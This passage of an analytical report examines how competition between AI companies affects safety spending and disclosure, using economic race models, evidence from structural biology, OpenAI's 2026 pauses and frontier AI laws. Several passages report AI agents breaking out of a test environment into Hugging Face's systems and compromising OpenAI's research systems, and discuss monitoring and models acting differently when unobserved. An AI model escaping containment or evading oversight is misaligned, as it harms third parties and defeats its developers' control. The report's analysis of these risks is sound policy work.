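Chinese companies might provide a sharper test of whether preemption drives investment in research automation. They compete in the same technology and can sell the same kinds of coding agents, but their leaders may not expect it to bring a decisive lead. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that companies there are "very application oriented" and mostly want to make money from AI, and that people on Chinese social media consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. If such companies automated their research as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic, belief in a decisive lead could hardly be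 the main cause. If they invested much less despite similar access to chips, that would be evidence for preemption. However, one professor's impression from 2025 cannot establish what Chinese leaders expect, and US limits on chip sales would complicate any comparison.

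## What racing does to safety spending

Safety work uses compute, staff and time that a company could use to move faster, so a company that fears coming second has a reason to spend less on it. The more the safety work would slow the company down, the stronger that reason is.

A modest amount of extra safety work may slow a company only slightly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the company doubled its safety research by taking compute from capability research, it would finish about 18 days later in the 18-month takeoff scenario from Gan's earlier paper, and its chance of beating one equal rival would fall from 50% to about 49%. If finishing first were worth an extra $100 billion, that percentage point would cost the company about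 $1 billion, while most of the benefit of a safer model would go to other people.

The company could also take compute for safety from its customers, which would reduce sales but keep its capability research on schedule. In Gan's newer model, a regulator decides how to split the compute and limits how much service customers can lose. Moving compute from customers to safety, especially early in the takeoff, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if full-speed development is assumed to be less dangerous. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. A company could therefore get much of the benefit without falling behind a rival, at least until lower sales leave it with less money for chips.

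### How a close rival reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which determines how quickly it could finish without precautions. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

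A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The prize for winning in this model is therefore e, the difference between a team's payoff when it succeeds and its payoff when a rival does.

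Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. With no rival, A would take every precaution. But if A kept its safety at even 0.8, its score would be only 0.1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, and it would rather have a 40% chance of success than let A win. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4. That gives it a score of 0.5, which B can't beat even with no precautions, so A still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

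If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.8. B could still win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of a payoff of 1. Letting A win would give B an 80% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which has the same expected value. So B gains nothing by cutting its safety to win, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

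s = Δ / e

Δ is the leader's lead in capability over the second team, and the safety level s cannot exceed 1, which is complete safety. If the lead shrinks by half, the leader has to give up half of its safety, unless the original lead was more than it needed for complete safety.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

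| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. They raise it even when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team's precautions only matter if it wins. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it loses less by dropping its precautions than it would with fewer rivals.

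Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are the safest in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, since information usually helps people make better decisions. But teams that know a race is close have a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

These risks are so high partly because a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. If capability ranged from 0 to 5 instead, cutting safety would have much less effect on who wins. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that know only their own capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 56% to 3%. With five such teams, it would be about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

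AI companies may be in this safer situation if doubling safety research delays them by only 18 days, but they are in the more dangerous one if making a system safe takes many months of testing that extra compute cannot shorten.

The model also treats safety only as a cost. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. A smaller accident that mainly hurt the company responsible would give that company more reason to be careful.

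### Racing for something with negative value

A firm may race to develop something it does not want. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe if it succeeds but delays AGI.

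When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

A simplified example that leaves out the value of time shows how this can happen. Several firms split $100 billion equally to spend on speed or safety, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster is 35% if it spent everything on safety, and rises steadily to 100% if it spent nothing on safety. Winning without a disaster is worth $100 billion, losing without one is worth nothing, and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion.

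| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning ($ billion) | Expected value of losing ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 48% | 4 | −48 |
| 3 | 25% | 51% | −2.5 | −51 |
| 5 | 29% | 54% | −7 | −54 |

With three firms, winning costs a firm $2.5 billion on average, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But losing costs $51 billion, since a rival's disaster hurts a firm as much as its own would. The prize is the difference, about $49 billion, which gives each firm a strong reason to race. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that because catastrophe would affect the firms anyway, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

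Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but raises it when their number is above the critical level. One explanation is impatience. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon. If they all have plenty of resources, it will come soon anyway, so they are freer to put more into safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to go slowly, because that postpones the loss. If their rivals have plenty of resources, going slowly postpones it very little, so they put more into speed.

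In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation for the same reason, since an industry-wide rule lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind.

This would explain how someone can take part in a race while asking for it to slow down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. In September, three days after OpenAI released its most capable model, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Warnings like this fit the model, but they could also come from sincere concern in someone who expects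 AI to do more good than harm.

### Why safety spending might not fall

Some safety work helps a company compete. A business that lets an AI agent use its computers wants one that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model", so the company evidently expects alignment to sell. However, customers will pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. They can tell when an agent ignores a request, but can't easily check whether it would behave differently with nobody watching. They also have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

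Accidents can also delay a company's research. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that this was one of two events that led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks. A company that foresees such interruptions might save time by spending more on security. Legal liability could add to the cost of an accident, as a later section discusses.

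Safety work may even determine how fast research moves. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A company that cannot tell what its agents are doing may not dare to use the best ones, in which case better monitoring would speed up its research. This effect is missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which any increase in safety lowers a team's score. But this incentive to invest in safety covers only the work that a company needs to use or sell its next model.

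Better AI could also make safety research cheaper, and OpenAI hopes to use its automated researcher for alignment. AI already does much of the routine checking at Anthropic, at a volume people could hardly handle themselves. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company's automated systems mark about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for closer checks every week and send the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

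AI that makes safety research cheaper may not increase safety. A company could spend less for the same protection, and the same AI makes capability research cheaper too. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace, and says that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

### How much spending would be justified

A company that spends on safety for these reasons may still spend much less than would be good for everyone else. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what a society should be willing to pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

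In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the chance of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a low estimate of 0.01 for η, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its GDP to reduce the risk.

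That calculation uses a deliberately cautious figure for how well spending works. In Jones's main case, the risk is also 1%, but enough spending could eliminate half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations.

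In 33% of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would not be worth spending anything. These calculations give no weight to people not yet born. If society cared even modestly about them, the figure for the main case would rise from 15.8% to 29.5%.

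A company's own incentives are far weaker. At $10 million a life, a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States has an expected cost of about $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $10 billion on average from the same risk, or about one three-thousandth as much. (Its owners and staff would also lose their lives, and whether this makes companies more careful is a matter for a later section.)

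Even a company with no rivals would have little financial reason to account for harm to everyone else, so low safety spending alone is poor evidence of a race. Less careful work in the areas where competition was strongest would be better evidence.

### What competition does to careful work

The Protein Data Bank, structural biologists' shared database, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when racing.

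Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand, such as its type and how many papers already covered it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. They could not simply compare races with other projects, because scientists choose what to work on.

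High-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. (If quality followed a bell curve, that would move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.) Scientists therefore tended to do less careful work on the most important proteins.

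The difficulty of studying important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures were lower quality. Hill and Stein found that allowing for measures of difficulty barely changed the results. For a better test, they compared publicly funded structural-genomics groups with other scientists. These groups aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier, so they care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the lower quality, it should have affected both groups equally, but quality fell more steeply with potential among the other scientists, who had more reason to race.

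In a survey experiment covering several fields of science, Hill and Stein also varied how competitive an imaginary project seemed. Scientists who believed competition was strong said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The damage in structural biology was mostly repairable, but repairing it cost more than having the first team take its time. Later teams usually produced better versions of the poor structures, though this nearly always took a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repeats since 1971.

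Research quality is only a rough proxy for safety. The reduced checking is the closest parallel, since an AI company in a hurry could also skip tests without outsiders ever knowing. But a scientist who publishes a poor structure leaves most of the work of fixing it to others, while an AI company would suffer at least some of the damage from its own accident. This could make AI companies more careful than biologists. On the other hand, repeating an experiment could not undo an AI catastrophe, so the same loss of care could do far more harm.

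### What AI companies spend

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures on safety spending. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan's starting point of 5% for safety and 50% for capabilities implies a higher share, about 9%.

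The figure probably understates Anthropic's safety effort. As IT之家 notes, safety research often needs much less compute than training the most advanced models, so a company could have many people working on safety and still use few chips for it. The figure also covers only one week, so it can't show whether the share falls when a competitor catches up.

Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on slowing development. This is weak evidence that rivals influence how it uses its resources, though the statement was about all of its measurements, not safety compute in particular.

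The amount is tiny by Jones's standard. If a company spent $50 billion a year on research compute, 6% of it would be $3 billion, or about 0.01% of US GDP. Even ten such companies would spend only a tenth of the 1% of GDP justified in most of Jones's simulations. Governments and other organisations could provide some of the rest, and money for salaries would add to the total, but neither seems likely to close the gap.

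In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The public promise did not protect safety research from other demands for compute, but those demands could have come from customers as easily as from a race.

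Anthropic was more explicit about its rivals when, in February 2026, it dropped a promise to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that holding back alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. His reasoning closely resembles that of the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which race because the danger will exist whether or not they take part.

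However, a company under pressure does not always cut safety work first. It can cut whatever matters least to the race, which may be a side project. When Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources away from other planned products.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's response to its security problems in the summer of 2026 is a useful test because the company slowed down while its rivals did not. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. According to Constantin, its largest planned training run was still on hold as of August 19.

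OpenAI also began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. This adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. If the monitoring covered a quarter of the company's compute, it would raise its total compute cost by 5%. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept that voluntarily, although another serious breach could have cost it more.

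On August 7, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The company restricted Astra to more secure research systems. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions greatly reduced work on the model that worried the company but hardly reduced reinforcement learning overall. The Next Web concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI similarly writes that when new controls limit one use of compute, researchers will naturally find others.

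The shift may still have made the research safer. If the other models were less capable, an accident with them would probably have done less damage. Some of the compute may also have gone to safety research, but OpenAI did not publish how researchers divided it. During the earlier pause, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was for testing improvements to safety and security.

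Moving the compute to other models also made the restrictions much less disruptive for OpenAI. The company could use nearly all of its chips while it secured Astra, and it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after restricting it. A company can more easily restrict a dangerous model when it can keep its researchers and chips busy, so this episode is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long delay to its research as a whole.

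Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not slow down in response to OpenAI's two-week pause, and said in August that it saw no need to pause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that a convincing commitment by one company will make others more cautious, but the pause was probably not such a commitment. OpenAI was fixing a problem of its own and had not promised to develop AI more slowly afterwards, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a slower race.

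## What racing does to disclosure

A racing company has reasons both to hide its work and to show it. Secrecy keeps useful knowledge from rivals and hides how close the company is to finishing. Disclosure can persuade a follower to give up, block a rival's patent, or attract staff and investors. Which reasons are stronger depends on the information, since disclosing a training method that rivals can copy has very different effects from disclosing a warning that a model is dangerous.

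### How long to keep a discovery secret

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms whose innovations improve at random moments. Each firm knows only its own progress, and either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has.

Suppose that improvements arrive once a year on average, and that each adds an average of $10 million to the value of an innovation. Research costs a firm $2 million a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the loser gets nothing. A firm with no rival would keep improving its innovation until it was worth $80 million. With a rival, the firm's target starts close to that level, because a rival that has only just begun almost certainly has nothing to patent. As time passes, the rival probably has something valuable to patent, so the firm's target falls, eventually to about $7.3 million.

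If the firms could see each other's progress, they would stop and patent by the time their two innovations were together worth about $14.5 million. Each firm's willingness to patent a small improvement makes the other willing to patent an even smaller one. Secrecy weakens this effect because neither firm knows whether the other is about to patent. Firms therefore disclose later, when their innovations are worth more.

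By the same reasoning, an AI company whose secrets leak easily may release smaller improvements sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that industrial espionage could help explain why US firms patented more from the mid-1980s. Their explanation is speculative, because US law also became more favorable to patents at about that time.

Stronger patent protection can lead firms to disclose later. If a patent let its owner capture only half of the innovation's value, the eventual target in the example would be $5.5 million instead of $7.3 million. A stronger patent makes waiting more attractive because each further improvement is worth more to the firm, while another year of research still costs $2 million. The result reverses when a patented idea is expensive to bring to market. If bringing it to market cost $5 million, increasing the owner's share of the value from half to all would lower the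 target from $15.5 million to $12.3 million.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, applied a related model to US seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than firms actually took. In their model, weakening patents until the industry could support only two firms instead of four produced a gain of 46%, mainly because firms with fewer rivals had less fear of preemption. With the number of firms held fixed, weakening patents produced a gain of only 5%. The data did not show how fast a new seed's value grew during research, so these figures depend on growth rates they chose to fit the industry's research times and returns.

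They also point out that nobody has systematically measured how much fear of preemption affects the timing of patents, though they cite some suggestive evidence. Cohen and Ichii studied patent interferences, disputes under the old US system over who had invented something first, and found that competition in patent races speeds up disclosure. A survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing found that firms took longer to disclose when they were not racing.

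Earlier disclosure can mean worse research. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) study researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to let their ideas mature before disclosing them. Charles Darwin faced this choice. He wanted to write a complete account of natural selection, but agreed to publish a short sketch in 1858 after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory.

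Suppose that an idea's value grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and that a rival has a 10% chance a month of making the same breakthrough. Ignoring interest, each researcher should publish after five months. After that, the idea's value grows by less than 10% a month, which doesn't make up for the risk of losing everything to the rival. If the rival's chance doubles to 20% a month, each should publish after two and a half months, and the published idea is worth 29% less.

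Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that a rise in patents does not prove that research has become more productive. The same caution applies to AI, because companies may announce more results with less work behind each if automated research makes breakthroughs more frequent. Tools that also help researchers develop their ideas would encourage companies to wait longer before announcing, because an idea that is still improving quickly is worth holding back for longer.

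### Publishing to influence a rival

A firm can also publish to change what its rivals do. Under patent law, an invention must be new compared with what is already public. *Publish or Perish*, a law review article from 2000, pointed out that a firm about to lose a patent race can therefore publish its findings to stop the winner from patenting them.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus found in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000) that a laggard has reason to publish only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader. A leader may publish to lower what its rival can expect to earn and so encourage it to quit. In Baker and Mezzetti's *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005), publishing also gives a firm more time, because it raises the standard that an invention must meet to earn a patent and so lengthens the race.

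Firms do publish defensively, to stop others from patenting their inventions. In 56 interviews, mostly with large German companies, Henkel and Pangerl (2008) found that 70% of the companies did this, some for as many as a third of their inventions. IBM had its own journal for this, but Bhaskarabhatla found that the company profited less from research it disclosed this way than from research it patented.

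Publishing unfinished work to scare off a rival is riskier, because it may also help the rival. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, considers a leader deciding whether to show an interim result to a follower. Disclosing shows that the leader is committed to the project, but a follower with a weaker result can use the disclosure to catch up part of the way.

Suppose finishing a product costs $60 million. The product's final value is equally likely to be anything from the value of the firm's interim result up to $100 million, and a firm that has to share the market keeps only 70% of that value. A follower that expects the leader to finish should continue only if its own interim result is worth at least $71 million. Suppose the follower's result is worth $50 million and a disclosure would close half the gap between the two firms.

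If the leader discloses a result worth $70 million, the value of the follower's own result rises to $60 million and the follower quits. If the disclosed result is worth $95 million, the follower's rises to $72.5 million and the follower stays in. A leader may therefore publish a promising result but hide an excellent one. Gill finds this pattern when competition between the finished products is weak and development costs are moderate. When development is cheap, the follower will continue regardless, so the leader discloses nothing.

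Cost also matters in the model in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), where a firm has reason to reveal a breakthrough only if research is expensive and its rival has not already revealed one.

A rival can also learn from an announcement that something is possible. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies leaders that announce a pending patent without giving technical details. If the leader and follower do very different research, the follower mostly learns that it may have to work around a patent, and may give up. If they do similar research, the follower learns that its own project will probably succeed, and invests more. Press releases by US firms fit this account, since firms announced patent applications more often in industries where companies' products, and probably their research, differed more.

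This difference matters for AI because the leading companies train similar kinds of models on similar chips. News that one of them has automated some part of research would probably encourage the others. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

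Blocking patents also matters less in AI, where companies protect their work mainly by keeping it secret and moving fast. Outsiders can rarely tell how a company trained a model, so a patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, and applying for one would usually mean publishing the method. Firms outside AI also rely on secrecy, and Angenendt and Ganglmair cite several surveys in which firms ranked it at or near the top of their ways of protecting inventions.

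### Methods

Rivals can use methods more directly than anything else a company might disclose, so preemption should lead companies to hide their methods, and to hide the newest and most useful ones longest.

AI labs' disclosure practices mostly fit what preemption would predict. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. Such a delay fits preemption better than permanent secrecy would, because a method loses most of its competitive value once rivals have found it themselves.

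*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index changed its indicators and added new companies, so part of the drop may not reflect greater secrecy. Meta published a detailed report on its Llama 3 models but not on Llama 4. A founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said it withheld figures on training compute because they could give competitors an idea of its approach.

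IBM scored 95. It sells AI to businesses but does not compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by being open. One company cannot establish a pattern, though, and IBM may instead be open because its customers demand more documentation.

Results from failed experiments also help rivals avoid repeating them. Companies have little reason to publish these results, and requiring them to might not help. Bobtcheff (2025) argues that a planner who mainly wants to prevent unprofitable investments may prefer negative results to stay private when competition is severe.

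### Capability levels

Preemption theory makes a less definite prediction about whether companies will disclose their capabilities. A leader gains by advertising its lead if that makes followers give up, but loses if it makes them hurry. Followers seem more likely to hurry, because AI companies do similar research and often overtake one another. A company with a strong new model therefore has reason to keep quiet about it for a while.

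This fits what Field and colleagues found when they interviewed 25 researchers. Seventeen expected the best research systems to increasingly stay inside companies or governments. One participant suggested that a company might never release its largest model and would instead use it to train cheaper ones to sell. Participants also saw limits to secrecy, including employees who leak milestones, a culture of boasting about capabilities and, in seven interviews, possible government intervention.

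A gap between internal and released models already exists, though its size is hard to judge from outside. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (December 2026) proposed that a company should have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a more capable one. Safety concerns, as well as fear of rivals, may contribute to the gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it.

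One way to tell these reasons apart is to look at how a company uses an unreleased model. A company worried about danger would probably limit its own use too, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, while one that wants to preempt its rivals would probably use the model as heavily as it can in its own research and keep it from everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI does. This is weaker evidence against the prediction of secrecy than it seems, because competitors cannot learn from the figures how to get the same results, and Anthropic redacted the parts of METR's assessment that it thought might help them.

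The idea that the companies publish the figures to discourage each other is hard to reconcile with the models. In Kocourek's model, a firm has nothing to gain by revealing a breakthrough after its rival has revealed one, yet both companies published figures in September. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's model, announcing success spurs on a rival that does similar research. Advertising is a simpler explanation, since both companies sell coding agents and need investors. Anthropic's stated aim of informing the public may also be sincere. The motive would be easier to judge if one company fell clearly behind. If it then stopped publishing, its figures were probably advertising, since a company that mainly wanted to inform the public would continue.

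Public knowledge of capabilities also affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the team with the slightest advantage always wins, it can make teams less careful. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. If luck also plays a part, public knowledge is often safer than each team knowing only its own capability, since teams that turn out to be far apart compete less. (Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to agree to slow down, which a later section covers.)

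### Safety findings

A safety finding may help everyone, including the company that publishes it, because an accident at a rival could hurt the whole industry. Preemption theory therefore predicts that companies will be less secretive about safety findings than about methods, unless a finding reveals how advanced their research is.

In Ding's model of this exception, a laboratory has proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability. If it warns the public, others can protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such capabilities, so a warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. A rival that believes this may speed up its research, which would hurt an advanced laboratory more than one without a lead.

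In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a dangerous capability are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that it faces an advanced one. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of the advanced laboratories issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would stay silent so often that too few warnings would come from them for the rival to gain by speeding up.

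A larger reward for reporting can therefore make the total risk of an accident higher than if nobody could issue a warning. With the larger reward, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after each warning. Ding finds that this cannot happen without an outside reward, because a laboratory that gains only by preventing an accident would not issue a warning if it expected the rival's response to cause more danger than the warning removed.

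In the example, adding a confidential channel reduces accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings alone, even though the channel reaches fewer of the people who could reduce the danger. When laboratories can choose between a public warning and a confidential report, nearly a third of each group reports, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to one another's warnings.

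Anthropic both withheld and disclosed information about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It announced that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, restricted access to it and started Project Glasswing to help others fix the vulnerabilities. It shared the details of unrepaired flaws privately but published the model's test results, so competitors could see how capable it was. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models, although Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

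A company that publishes some safety findings may still be hiding others. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of every test a company has run, which would show whether companies with larger leads report less.

### Incidents

Rivals usually learn little of value from hearing that a company had a security breach or that one of its agents misbehaved. Preemption therefore gives a company only a weak reason to hide an incident, unless the incident reveals a new capability or reporting it would lead to a long interruption. Embarrassment, lawsuits and regulation are stronger reasons to hide one.

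One of the clearest cases of delayed disclosure fits other reasons better than racing. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, from The New York Times. According to the newspaper, executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. News of the hack would hardly have helped a competitor build a better model, though admitting to weak security might have attracted other thieves.

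Companies have less choice about disclosing an incident when it affects somebody else. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and to warn its users. METR also published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved. When an agent causes trouble only inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it, so public records probably miss many more such incidents.

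### What the law requires

The main law that directly covers internal use is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

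The public does not see these summaries. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. It does not have to disclose how capable its unreleased models are, how much of its research is done by AI, or how much computing power it uses for safety. It can also remove trade secrets from what it publishes.

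Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a breach like OpenAI's in 2023 would not qualify. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

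The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But it exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company that used a model only to build its successor would therefore largely escape these duties until it put either model on the market.

An AI model that does research can affect a race long before its release, so rules that begin at release can miss that effect. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR recommends periodic risk assessments of a whole company, which it considers much more promising for detecting misalignment than examining a single model at release. California's quarterly summaries are a step in this direction. They are confidential, so they give rivals little reason to speed up, but a state office that receives only a summary may not learn enough to act.

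## What weapons and space races show about fear of a rival

When rivals keep their progress secret, each has to guess how far the other has got, and a wrong guess can start a race or prolong one. Outsiders can rarely check such guesses in AI because the companies' internal records are private. But governments have released many records of their races during the Second World War and the Cold War, so historians can compare what each side believed about its rival with what was true.

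### The atomic bomb

The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as their project moved from research to production. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and was assuming that German scientists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier.

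At about the same time, the German authorities decided not to prioritize a bomb. They thought it would take more effort than Germany could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Each side judged its rival by its own prospects, so the Americans grew more afraid as a bomb came to seem feasible, while the Germans, who thought the task nearly hopeless, saw little to fear. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how captured German physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

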